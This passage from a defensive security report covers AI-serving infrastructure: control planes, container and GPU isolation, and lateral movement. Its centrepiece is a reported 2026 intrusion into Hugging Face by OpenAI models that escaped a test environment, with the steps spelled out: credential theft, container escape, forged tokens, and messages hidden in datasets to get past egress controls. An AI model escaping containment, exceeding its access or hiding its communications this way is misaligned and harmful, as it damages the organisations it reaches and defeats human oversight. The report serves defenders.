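Commands that load adapters have a different weakness. They are off by default. When an operator turns them on, the API key protects them, but customers use the same key to chat, so a customer could load an adapter that changes what other people receive. vLLM's developers tell operators to let only trusted administrators reach these commands.

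vLLM's gRPC interface, which has no login, also combines requests for answers with commands to the engine. A development mode adds even more dangerous commands, including one that can call any of the engine's internal functions. Plugins can even silently replace the server's existing addresses, although vLLM loads such plugins only if the operator names them.

The proxy that vLLM's developers recommend can block all these commands from outside, but it can't stop an intruder on another node who connects directly to the engine. Operators therefore also need a network rule that lets only the proxy and the administrators' tools reach the engine's port.

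### Controllers below the operating system

CVE-2024-54085, the login bypass in AMI's firmware for management controllers, gave attackers control of the hardware itself. They could have shut down servers, installed altered firmware or possibly damaged components permanently.

Many operators put these controllers on a separate management network, which is sensible but doesn't stop attacks from the server itself. Eclypsium, the firmware security company that discovered the flaw, reported that attackers could also exploit it through an internal link between the server's operating system and the controller. An intruder who becomes administrator on one GPU node could therefore go through its controller to reach the management network, even if the node's ordinary network card has no route there. The controllers of all the other servers are on the same network, so the intruder could use it to move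 between machines.

Fabric managers are programs that control the fast links between GPUs. On an InfiniBand network, the subnet manager assigns addresses, chooses routes and divides the machines into partitions that can't exchange data. Inside large GPU servers, NVIDIA's Fabric Manager sets up the switches that let one GPU read another's memory. An attacker who controlled such a program could cut the links between a running model's GPUs. If the operator relies on partitions to keep tenants apart, the attacker might also remove that separation.

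Fabric managers have had ordinary flaws too. In November 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0130, an authentication error in its InfiniBand management software that an attacker could trigger through the management network. There is far less public evidence of attacks on fabric managers than on Ray or Kubernetes. Fabric managers may be harder to reach, or operators may not be looking for attacks on them.

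### Separating the networks

The easiest way to protect a control plane is to make it unreachable for anyone who doesn't need it. Users' requests, traffic between workers, and management commands can each have their own network. Within a machine, commands can have their own port, so a firewall can filter them separately from chat messages. vLLM doesn't offer a separate command port for its web interface, so the proxy has to distinguish commands from chat messages by URL.

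This would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns at the first step, since the attackers found their victims by searching the internet for open dashboards. Bishop Fox's researchers recommended it when they reported the flaw. The main drawback is inconvenience, because developers can no longer open a dashboard from anywhere and somebody has to maintain the rules as services change. Separate wiring and switches for the management controllers also cost money.

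Workers should also have no route to management interfaces. By default, all containers in a Kubernetes cluster can connect to each other. Operators can restrict this with network policies, which work only if the cluster's networking software enforces them. A policy that let only the API server contact the admission check in ingress-nginx would have blocked attacks on CVE-2025-1974 from other containers. Operators can also disable the internal link between a management controller and the operating system where the manufacturer allows it, but they may lose some monitoring and update tools that use it.

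Some workers need to contact the control plane. For example, when a Ray cluster on Kubernetes grows automatically, one of its programs has to request more containers from the API server. Each exception gives an intruder another path, and a forgotten one can remain for years.

### Why a private network isn't enough

Ray's developers, like PyTorch's and vLLM's, advise users to rely mainly on network isolation for security. Following that advice would have protected the ShadowRay victims from those attackers, but it would not have stopped several of the other attacks.

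Attackers could exploit CVE-2025-62593 through a developer's browser, which was already inside the network boundary. PCPJack searches a victim's internal network for Ray clusters and submits jobs to them, so an intruder who gets in through an unrelated web application can reach a cluster that was never exposed to the internet. CVE-2025-1974 required only access to the cluster's internal network, which any compromised container had. The AMI flaw could let an attacker move between servers over a management network.

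In each of these cases, software accepted a command because of where it came from. The remedy is to check who sent the command and limit what that sender may do. Ray's security guide describes the new tokens as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement for it. A token doesn't protect a flawed program from an attacker who can exploit it before logging in. Isolation doesn't replace tokens either, so operators need both.

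### Identities and permissions

With mutual authentication, both ends of a connection prove their identity, usually with digital certificates. Each program needs its own certificate, because a shared one shows only that the sender belongs to the cluster. If the admission check in ingress-nginx had required the API server's certificate, an attacker in another container could not have given it a malicious rule. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, a platform for running models, authenticates and encrypts the traffic inside Ray clusters and manages the certificates automatically. Managing certificates without such automation takes considerable work, and one expired certificate can stop a cluster. An intruder who takes over a worker also gets that worker's certificate.

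That makes the worker's permissions important. Google Cloud advises operators to create a separate service account for each Ray cluster's part of Kubernetes and to give it no roles until it needs one. Since Ray jobs don't normally call the Kubernetes API, operators can also configure Kubernetes not to place the account's token in the jobs' containers, so PCPJack would find no token to use there. Narrow roles would also have limited the damage from the KubeRay program that Oligo found with administrator rights.

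The main drawback of narrow roles is the staff time they take. Someone has to work out which permissions each program needs, and a missing one may show up only when a busy service tries to add capacity at night. This is probably why so many programs keep the broad permissions they started with. An operator with limited time can start by narrowing the accounts that can read all Secrets, run commands in other containers or create new roles, since any of these permissions can lead to control of the whole cluster.

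Admission rules limit what even an authorized account can start. PCPJack tries to escape from its container by creating a new one with access to the node's files, and a rule against such containers would stop that attempt. GPU drivers and monitoring programs often need the same access, so operators have to write exceptions for them and make sure nothing else can use them.

The checking program also becomes part of the attack surface, as happened with ingress-nginx. Operators must decide whether Kubernetes rejects every change or lets changes through when the program fails. Rejecting every change means a small fault can prevent repairs to the cluster, while letting changes through gives an attacker a reason to crash the program.

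### One way in for administrators

Administrators can all use one path to reach the dashboards, the API server and the management controllers. A common design is a bastion host, a closely guarded machine that every administrator must log in to before connecting to anything else. For Ray clusters, Bishop Fox recommends a bastion host, or a proxy with a login if people need the dashboard from outside the isolated network. Red Hat's platform takes the second approach and puts Ray's dashboard behind the same login as its other tools.

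If the management controllers accept connections only from the bastion, an outsider can't use AMI's flaw over the network. The bastion can also record who connected and what they did, and send the records to a machine that the bastion's administrators can't alter. The first ShadowRay attackers worked for months before Oligo reported them. If every legitimate job had reached the cluster through one path, a job from anywhere else would have stood out.

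Attackers have good reason to target the bastion, and an outage there would leave nobody able to manage the cluster. Operators therefore keep a second, emergency way in, which they also need to protect and test. A bastion does little to stop an attacker who takes over an administrator's laptop during a session, because the attacker's commands arrive under the administrator's identity and through the approved route.

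### Separate clusters

Ray isn't designed to isolate jobs within a cluster, and its developers tell operators to use separate clusters for work that must be isolated. vLLM's developers likewise treat everyone who can run code in a Ray cluster as equally trusted. Kubernetes roles can't isolate two teams that share a Ray cluster from each other.

A company might therefore have one cluster for research, where people install new packages and try unfamiliar models, and another that serves customers. Oligo found passwords for production databases on some of the clusters in the first ShadowRay campaign. An intruder in a research cluster that held only test data and its own credentials would have found much less. The separation has to include credentials, because an intruder who finds a key to the production weights in the research cluster can use it to steal them.

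Separate clusters are the most expensive measure. Each needs its own control plane and people to maintain it, and idle GPUs in one can't easily take on work from another. Large operators can reduce the idle time somewhat by moving whole machines between clusters, after wiping them and checking their firmware. A small company with eight GPUs may have to choose between a shared cluster and one that sits idle half the day. If it shares, it can still run one team's work at a time, replace the credentials between sessions, and avoid having customers' data and unfamiliar code on the machines at the same time.

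## How well do containers, virtual machines and GPUs separate workloads?

Few operators can afford a separate cluster for every team or customer, so tenants often share nodes and sometimes GPUs. Most operators separate tenants with containers, which are a fairly weak boundary, and giving a container access to a GPU weakens that boundary further. Virtual machines separate tenants better, but they can't separate users who share an inference engine.

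### What a container shares with its host

A node's containers share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A program in a container sends all its requests to this kernel, and a flaw there can let the program break out and take control of the node, which is called a container escape.

In June 2026, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for four years, according to *容器逃逸*, a page on container escapes from the Taiwanese news site iThome. Copy Fail, a 2026 flaw, let an ordinary program alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Containers on a host share these copies, so a program in one container could change what every other tenant's programs read, while the files on disk looked normal. This account comes from E2B, which sells virtual-machine sandboxes and so benefits from the comparison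 with containers, but any kernel that containers share has this weakness.

To use a GPU, a container needs access to the device and a set of libraries that match the host's driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, a collection of helper programs, sets these up when the container starts. The helpers need root privileges on the host, yet they work on a container image that may come from a customer or a stranger. Once the container is running, it sends requests to the GPU driver, much of which runs inside the shared kernel. Shi and colleagues put the driver's size at 1.4 million lines of code.

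### Four flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit

In September 2024, Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that let a malicious container image gain access to the host's files. It was a time-of-check time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something, such as where a file path leads, and an attacker changes it before the program acts on the result. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* reports that an attacker could then control the whole machine. The flaw affected the toolkit's default configuration but, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132*, did not affect operators who used CDI, a different way of describing devices to a container.

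Wiz withheld the technical details for months so that NVIDIA and the cloud providers could fix their systems. The first fix was incomplete and left a flaw of the same class, CVE-2025-23359.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which the company's researchers reported at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. A container image can carry environment variables, which are named settings for the programs inside it. One of the toolkit's helpers ran outside the container as root but inherited these settings from the image. Some settings affect what code a program loads, so a malicious image could run its own code inside the helper and take over the node. The attacker didn't need to corrupt any memory, because the helper accepted settings from an untrusted image.

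NVIDIA announced the fix on July 15, 2025. According to The Hacker News, the fixed versions are 1.17.8 of the toolkit and 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Wiz's analysis lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), ends the affected range at 25.3.0, as do Wiz's own upgrade instructions. Administrators who couldn't update could disable the vulnerable helper, which only provides compatibility between versions of NVIDIA's software.

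| Flaw | Class | CVSS score | Affected toolkit versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Time-of-check time-of-use | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Time-of-check time-of-use | 8.3 | Before 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Loading code from an untrusted place | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Time-of-check time-of-use | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 |

Wiz estimated that the third flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News. Neither the article nor Wiz's analysis explains the number. It is probably the share of cloud accounts Wiz scans for its customers that had a vulnerable version installed. Far fewer were in real danger, because an attacker first had to get a malicious image onto the machine. That is easy on a service that runs customers' containers on shared GPUs, and much harder at a company that builds all its own images. It made no difference whether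 the machine was reachable from the internet. CISA recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment the day after the flaw was published.

The fourth flaw appeared in July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another time-of-check time-of-use error, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround, only an update to version 1.19.1. Three flaws of this class in less than two years suggest that the individual repairs don't fix the underlying problem, which is that a program with root privileges has to handle files that a tenant controls.

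Wiz's researchers conclude that operators shouldn't rely on containers alone to separate tenants and should add at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security, but it has direct evidence. Its researchers had used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two services that run other people's models.

### The driver and the break-in at NHN Cloud

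Updating the toolkit does not fix flaws in the GPU driver. On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 driver flaws, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). NVIDIA rated 63 high and 35 medium. The flaws affect the driver's kernel-level code and firmware, among other parts, and can lead to code execution, privilege escalation or data leaks.

Two months later, attackers broke into NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider that runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* dates the first known intrusion to November 29. According to NHN Cloud, the attackers used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. The company later found malicious code on some of its hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines and keep them apart. Some customers' virtual machines had also communicated with an outside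 system.

This looks like an escape from a container through two layers of isolation, but NHN Cloud hasn't explained how the attackers got from the container to the hypervisors. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) mentions that the company also disabled the interface of a compromised management tool, so the attackers may have reached the hypervisors through the control plane instead. NHN Cloud hasn't named the driver flaw, so other operators can't tell whether they have fixed it.

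Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*, reports that NHN Cloud denied any data theft, while ThreatRoundup reports only that the company hasn't confirmed any. ThreatRoundup's account is safer to rely on because NHN Cloud was still investigating.

### A second kernel between tenant and host

An operator can put another kernel between the tenant's program and the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, does this with an ordinary program that imitates a Linux kernel. It handles most of the container's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel. This slows down programs that constantly read files or use the network, but hardly affects arithmetic on the GPU. However, gVisor forwards approved GPU requests to the host's driver, so a tenant can still reach a flaw in the driver code that handles them.

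A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the hypervisor gives it a share of the physical machine. A kernel flaw like Copy Fail therefore affects only the tenant's own kernel. Each kernel needs some extra memory, and virtualization adds a small delay to network and disk traffic. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start quickly enough to run a single task. Vercel, a hosting company, calls them the standard way to run untrusted code for AI agents.

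MicroVMs, or the software they depend on, also have flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (October 2026) described a flaw that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found during a $1 million hacking challenge at Vercel. He used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis. Vercel runs each customer's code in Firecracker, a microVM program. Firecracker worked as designed, but the host's kernel mishandled certain network packets from inside the virtual machine.

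Yibelo showed on Vercel's live service that each packet could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory, so copying a megabyte would take only some 31,000 packets. On his own machines, set up like Vercel's, he also crashed the host and gained administrator control of it. He did not take control of any host at Vercel, and Vercel found no case of anyone reading a customer's files.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.3. The repair adds a check in five places in the kernel's networking code, and its author calls it "a defence in depth measure". Any provider whose virtual machines run on a Linux host with the flawed code may need the same repair.

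The type of sandbox is only a rough guide to its strength. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products in *AI Code Sandboxes* on six measures, including how much of the host a guest can reach, the record of past flaws, and how quickly flaws are fixed. They found that no single measure is enough to rank the products.

### Sharing out the GPUs

Virtual machines protect GPU workloads best when each tenant gets whole GPUs. In passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a physical GPU to one virtual machine, which runs its own copy of the driver. An attacker who exploits that driver gains control of a virtual machine they already rent. The GPU runs at nearly full speed, but nobody else can use it when its tenant leaves it idle. The operator also has to clear the GPU's memory and make sure its firmware is intact before the next tenant uses it. Not every microVM program supports passthrough.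 Firecracker's developers left out most devices to keep it small, so operators who need GPUs often choose QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor.

Smaller models may need only part of a GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides some data-center GPUs into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units. This separates tenants much better than having them take turns on the whole GPU, and one tenant's heavy load doesn't slow the others much. But the parts share the GPU's firmware, and tenants in containers also share the host's driver. NVIDIA also sells vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU through a program on the host. The September 2026 disclosures included a critical flaw in that software.

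| Boundary | What tenants still share | Cost in speed | GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Kernel and GPU driver | Almost none | Through the host's driver |
| gVisor | Part of the kernel's functions; GPU driver | Slower files and network | Approved requests go to the host's driver |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and host kernel | Small | Needs passthrough, which some products lack |
| Whole-GPU passthrough | Hypervisor and host kernel | Small | One tenant per GPU |
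| Partitioned GPU | GPU firmware and often the driver | Each tenant gets a fixed fraction | Up to seven tenants per GPU |
| Dedicated node | Network, storage and control plane | None, but GPUs may sit idle | One tenant for all of the node's GPUs |

The simpler choices at the bottom of the table suit large models. A model that fills eight GPUs takes up a whole server anyway, so a dedicated node costs its operator little extra. The choice is harder for small models and services that run customers' own code, where sharing saves the most money.

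Hardware can also fail to separate workloads. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports a Rowhammer attack, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows change. GPU error correction should repair such changes, but GPUThor got past it and gained root access to the host. The attack was shown on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and may not work on NVIDIA's H100 and similar data-center GPUs, which use a different kind of memory.

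### Keeping users apart inside one engine

None of these boundaries separates customers who chat with the same model, because a single engine processes their prompts in shared batches. Shi and colleagues designed GIFT for this situation. In their threat model, the attacker has complete control of the engine, as in their experiment with Alice and Bob, but the operating system and hypervisor are secure.

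GIFT keeps users' data encrypted while the engine's CPU code handles it, since that code can move the data without reading it. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them. Only the user and a small program called the monitor have the key. The engine schedules the encrypted tokens as usual. The monitor runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only program that can operate the GPUs. It decrypts the tokens on their way to the GPU, records which user owns each section of GPU memory, and encrypts the results with the owner's key before returning them to the engine.

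The engine still chooses each calculation, so an attacker could request one that mixes two users' data. The monitor therefore checks a rule describing where a calculation's inputs and outputs go before running it. If inputs belonging to different users would end up in the same result, the monitor blocks the calculation. According to the researchers' analysis, this would have prevented the attack on Alice and Bob.

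Tracking every number on the GPU would be far too slow, so GIFT tracks ownership by row or by block of the KV cache. For example, when a calculation adds the same model values to 32 rows of 5,120 numbers, one row per user, the conventional method needs seven tracking operations per number, or about 1.1 million in total. GIFT needs two per row plus one, or 65 in total, and runs them on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier calculations.

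On a server with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced vLLM's maximum throughput by up to 4.1%. The reduction was at most 2.3% for DistServe, a research engine that runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs. In one test, encrypting the parts of the KV cache that the engine moves to ordinary memory would have reduced throughput by 11%. The monitor instead keeps them unencrypted in its own protected memory, which lowered the loss to 1.9%.

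This overhead seems acceptable for a commercial service, but adopting GIFT would take considerable work. Someone has to help write a rule for each new type of GPU calculation, and GIFT covers 29 families so far. If a calculation's code is secret, its rule has to be inferred from sampled inputs and outputs, which can miss a leak. Safety filters on the ordinary processor would see only encrypted text, so an operator would have to move them into the protected part. GIFT also doesn't prevent an attacker from corrupting answers or stopping the service, and it ignores side channels, such as response times that reveal information.

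### Keeping data from the machine's owner

A customer who rents a virtual machine normally has to trust the provider, because whoever controls the hypervisor can read the machine's memory. Confidential computing removes much of the need for that trust by having the processor encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read. Recent GPUs such as the H100 extend this protection by encrypting data sent between the processor and GPU and blocking outside access to the GPU's memory. An intruder who takes over the host then finds only encrypted data from other tenants' confidential virtual machines.

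Customers use attestation to verify that the protection is switched on. The hardware computes a hash of the software it started and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the chip. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected one. The customer sends prompts, encryption keys or weights only if both checks pass.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. A confidential virtual machine running an old version of vLLM passes attestation but is as easy to attack through vLLM as any other machine running that version. Shi and colleagues therefore built a second version of their system, GIFT-CC, which places the monitor inside a confidential virtual machine and leaves the engine outside. Users then don't have to trust the engine or the provider's operating system.

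On one H100, GIFT-CC lowered throughput by up to 6.7% compared with the same engine without any protection. Compared with an engine that already used confidential computing, the loss was at most 2.4%, so the hardware's encryption caused most of the overall loss. The overall loss rose to 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, largely because communication between the processor and GPU was slower. The researchers had only one suitable GPU, so their figures don't cover large models whose workers exchange data across several GPUs or nodes.

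GIFT-CC still relies on a trusted GPU driver, which runs beside the monitor. The researchers consider this reasonable partly because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, had no public CVEs in the past decade. That is weak reassurance, because NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in September under the name of its display driver, and a search for CUDA alone would probably miss them.

Physical access is a more basic problem. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5 memory. They placed a device they had built for less than $1,000 between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors' encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same coded text. The researchers used the repeated patterns to recover secret keys on both Intel and AMD servers, including Intel attestation keys. Someone with an attestation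 key can sign a false report that an unprotected machine is protected. The attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the processor's protection.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are out of scope for these features. That is reasonable for customers who mainly fear remote intruders, since the attack requires someone to open the server, but less reassuring for those who fear the provider itself. GIFT-CC's threat model includes physical attacks by a provider's administrator and relies on the hardware to stop them. An administrator with a stolen attestation key could pose as a genuine monitor and receive users' encryption keys. Customers who rely on attestation therefore need to know who has physical access to the servers.

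## How does an intruder spread from one machine, and what stops it?

An intruder who breaks out of a container controls one node. The harm they can do next depends on which other machines, accounts and keys they can reach from there. Spreading from that node to other machines is called lateral movement. The most detailed public example from an AI company is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began with a malicious dataset and gave the intruder administrator rights on several clusters.

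### From a dataset to several clusters

The intruder was a set of OpenAI models that had left an isolated test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a much fuller timeline on July 27. The company reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the timeline's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The intruder spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

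Hugging Face has workers that open the datasets people upload, which can include settings that specify where the data is. The intruder first used these settings to point a worker at outside addresses and the cloud's metadata service. The loading program had a list of permitted addresses and rejected every attempt, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells credential-management tools. But the list didn't apply to files on the worker itself. When the intruder pointed the settings at those files, the worker returned its source code and environment variables, including cloud keys and a database password. A separate flaw in how the loading program handled templates then let the intruder run code on the worker.

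Code on the worker could contact the metadata service directly. The intruder read the node's temporary cloud credentials there and used them to log in to the cluster's API server as the node. The intruder then requested tokens for a storage driver's service accounts, which could create containers anywhere in the cluster. No admission rule rejected dangerous containers. As trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes, the intruder started a container with access to the node's files, became root on the node, and spread to eleven nodes. Trinh and Nguyen (2023) had already published this route from container to node to cluster.

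With these rights the intruder could read the cluster's Secrets, one of which held 136 keys. One key admitted new machines to Hugging Face's private network. The network runs on Tailscale, software that links machines in different places as if they shared a local network. Tailscale reports that the intruder used the key to enroll 181 nodes. Another key belonged to a broker, a program through which other services connected to the clusters. Many clusters accepted this key and gave it full administrator rights. The intruder controlled two clusters within one second, then reached most of the others that accepted the key.

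Most of this happened on Saturday, July 11. The intruder gained root access at 19:53 UTC, logged in to an internal database six minutes later, started reading the Secrets at 20:23 and had administrator rights on other clusters at 22:43. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) attributes 7,677 of the recorded actions to that day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most actions in the whole campaign failed. By Delinea's count, only 271 belonged to the phases in which the intruder moved through the internal systems. A person could have taken those steps too, but would probably have needed much longer to find them among thousands of failed attempts.

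### What the intruder reached

The intruder opened only five customer datasets, which apparently held solutions to hacking tests. It also read records of searches on the dataset server and the internal database behind that server. Hugging Face found no changes to the database and no sign of bulk copying in its network logs. It also found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its container images and published packages were clean.

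The intruder also gained write access to some internal code repositories. It proposed a change to test the build system, but restrictions on what that system may run blocked the attack, and no malicious change shipped.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that logs showing no bulk copying don't prove that no data left. The account of the incident also comes from the victim, Hugging Face, and noze noted that no outside forensic report had confirmed it. But Hugging Face published several embarrassing details about its own mistakes, which makes its account more credible than the short notice companies usually publish.

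The intruder's caution makes the incident a poor guide to what a destructive attacker could do. Every destructive command it sent to the cloud provider was a dry run, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out. According to Delinea, the node's cloud permissions denied every command that would have changed something, so this account could not have done much damage in the cloud. The administrator rights on the clusters could have allowed more damage.

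### The boundaries that failed

At each stage, a boundary that should have contained the intruder was missing or too weak.

| Stage | Boundary that failed | Control that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to worker | Between an uploaded file and the program that reads it | Workers without standing credentials |
| Worker to node | Between a container and the node's identity | A blocked metadata service; admission rules against privileged containers |
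| Node to stored keys | Between one node and the whole cluster's Secrets | Short-lived workload identities |
| Cluster to company network | Between the cluster and internal systems | Default-deny network rules |
| One cluster to the others | Between clusters | A separate account for each cluster |
| Company network to the internet | Between a worker and outside sites | Egress control |
| Alert to response | Between the monitoring system and the staff | Alerts that reach a person at weekends |

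Hugging Face has since adopted several of these controls. It fixed the two dataset flaws, blocked containers' access to the metadata service, tightened its admission rules and moved more programs to workload identities. It shut down the broker to rebuild it.

The company also replaced all the credentials in its infrastructure, including those on clusters the intruder never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch as a precaution. Delinea argues that this was the right response, because an owner of shared, long-lived keys can't prove where an intruder has not been. Delinea sells an alternative to such keys, but the scale of the cleanup supports its argument.

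### Counting what a worker can reach

An operator can look for routes like these in advance by drawing the system as a graph. Each asset is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if someone who controls A can get to B through a network connection or with a credential. An asset is reachable from a worker if a chain of arrows leads from the worker to the asset.

Suppose an intruder on a worker can directly reach a cache, the metadata service and the API server. The metadata service gives out a cloud role (a set of permissions in the provider's cloud), and that role gives access to the model registry, where the company keeps its weights. Through the API server, the intruder can reach all the other nodes, which count here as one asset. The intruder can therefore reach six assets in total.

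| Links removed from the worker | Assets still reachable | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cache, metadata service, cloud role, model registry, API server, other nodes | 6 |
| API server | Cache, metadata service, cloud role, model registry | 4 |
| Metadata service | Cache, API server, other nodes | 3 |
| Both | Cache | 1 |

Removing two of the graph's six arrows cuts the number of reachable assets from six to one. The worker no longer has a route to the registry or the cloud role, even though the operator hasn't changed either of them.

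The figure of three holds only if the other nodes cannot contact the metadata service. If they can, blocking only the first worker's link leaves all six assets reachable, because the intruder can go through the API server to another node and get the cloud role there. The block therefore has to cover every node, and Hugging Face's new block applies to all its workloads.

A forgotten credential can also give an intruder a route to an asset. If the worker's environment variables include a key to the registry, and the network lets the worker connect to it, the intruder can still reach two assets after the operator has removed both links. The cache may also lead to other assets, since an intruder could exploit a flaw like the one in LMCache to take over the cache server and use all its links. A count of reachable assets doesn't reflect their importance, and a cache adds as much to it as a store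 of secret weights, so operators should look at which assets remain reachable as well as how many.

An attack can also start outside a worker, for example in the container of vLLM's demonstration code tool. This container has no network isolation by default and can have many of the same arrows on the graph as a compromised worker. vLLM's developers warn that code in the container could also attack PyTorch's unprotected links between nodes.

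### Leaving fewer credentials to steal

Standing credentials keep working until someone revokes them. Any flaw that lets an intruder read a program's environment exposes all the credentials stored there, even if the intruder can't run code. A worker program is safest when it holds no standing credentials. One that only converts datasets, for example, could receive each file from another program and return the result without a cloud key or database password of its own.

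Other workers need some access, perhaps to load weights. A workload identity is the credentials a running program uses to authenticate to other services, and the platform can issue them as a short-lived token. Each program gets its own identity, so a token for loading weights doesn't give access to a customer database. By contrast, any container that can contact the metadata service may be able to use the whole node's identity.

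Before operators block the metadata service, they have to switch the programs that rely on it to workload identities, or those programs will stop working. Leaving the service open and watching for suspicious requests is a weak alternative. Microsoft notes that AI containers often have legitimate reasons to contact the service, so an intruder's request looks like a routine one.

Short token lifetimes help less if the intruder can request new tokens. At Hugging Face, the intruder got 24-hour tokens from the API server and could presumably have requested more. The analysis by trackr.live also discusses making each token valid for only one service. This would stop an intruder from using a stolen storage token at the API server, but not from requesting a token for the API server. Operators also need to limit who may request tokens, and for which accounts.

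The intruder also stole the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. It could then make valid tokens itself, and the program that normally issued them had no record of the forgeries. Hugging Face observed the intruder using the forged tokens only to read the intruder's own private datasets.

Encrypting the stored key would not have prevented the theft, because Kubernetes decrypts a Secret for anyone with permission to read it. trackr.live recommends a key service that signs tokens but never releases the key. An intruder who took over the issuing program could still ask this service to sign false tokens, so a small program in front of it should check what each token permits. The extra step slows token issuance, and no tokens could be issued while the key service was down.

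Replacing a stolen signing key doesn't immediately stop an intruder from using it. Services keep copies of the public key they use to check signatures, and each may accept forged tokens until it refreshes its copy or the tokens expire. An operator who doesn't know how long that takes can't tell when the intruder has lost access.

The network key that admitted 181 nodes was reusable and long-lived. Tailscale found no flaw in its software but wrote that it should still have been able to prevent the intrusion. It suggests keeping long-lived keys in a vault that gives programs only temporary ones, or sending requests through a proxy that adds the key, so that the program never holds it. An intruder on a worker could still send requests through the proxy, but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Tailscale sells such a proxy and says most of its customers haven't looked at it yet.

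The broker's credential was probably the most damaging, because it worked on so many clusters. With a separate account for each cluster, the same theft would have given access to only one. Separate accounts also make logs more useful, since logs of a shared credential don't show which cluster or program used it. Separate accounts take more work to create, renew and remove, though automation can do most of it.

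Services can also check where a request comes from. The node was in Hugging Face's cluster, but the intruder used its credentials from two outside hosting companies. Hugging Face has promised tighter limits on where its credentials work, and tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places. These measures would force an intruder to operate from the compromised machine, where defenders are more likely to notice.

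### Closing the network by default

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them. Under a default-deny rule, two machines can't connect unless the operator has permitted that connection. Two of Hugging Face's databases show how much this can matter. The intruder logged in to the internal database with the password from the worker's environment, but both attempts to reach the main production database timed out. That database accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses.

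The list of permitted connections for a serving worker can be short. It has to receive requests from the gateway, exchange data with the other workers that run the same model, and reach the cache. At startup, it may also need to reach the storage that holds the weights. It doesn't normally need the build system or another team's workers. Forgotten connections are hard to find. Operators can record traffic for a few weeks before enforcing the rules, but they may miss a job that runs once a quarter.

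Egress control limits what a machine may send out and to whom. It makes it harder for an intruder to receive instructions and remove stolen data. (Caps on the amount of data that may leave can also slow the theft of weights.)

According to noze, Hugging Face's intruder communicated through a service that captures web requests, using more than a hundred single-use addresses, and through public sites for sharing text and files. Blocking addresses with a bad reputation would have done little, because legitimate users visit these sites every day. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked this traffic.

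Even that list might not have stopped the intruder. It hid messages in datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, and when it found direct outgoing traffic blocked, it used an application hosted on the platform as a relay. Hugging Face's workers presumably need access to the platform. A stricter design would send their traffic through a proxy that also checks the account and action in each request. The proxy could then let a worker save its results but not write to an unrelated account's dataset.

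### Traffic that the filters miss

Host firewalls and Kubernetes network rules usually filter packets in the operating system's kernel. The fast links between GPU servers often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the kernel in each transfer. This makes RDMA useful for moving KV caches and intermediate results, but the traffic also bypasses the kernel's filters. An operator might test a default-deny rule and see it block an ordinary connection, while the same two machines can still reach each other over the GPU network.

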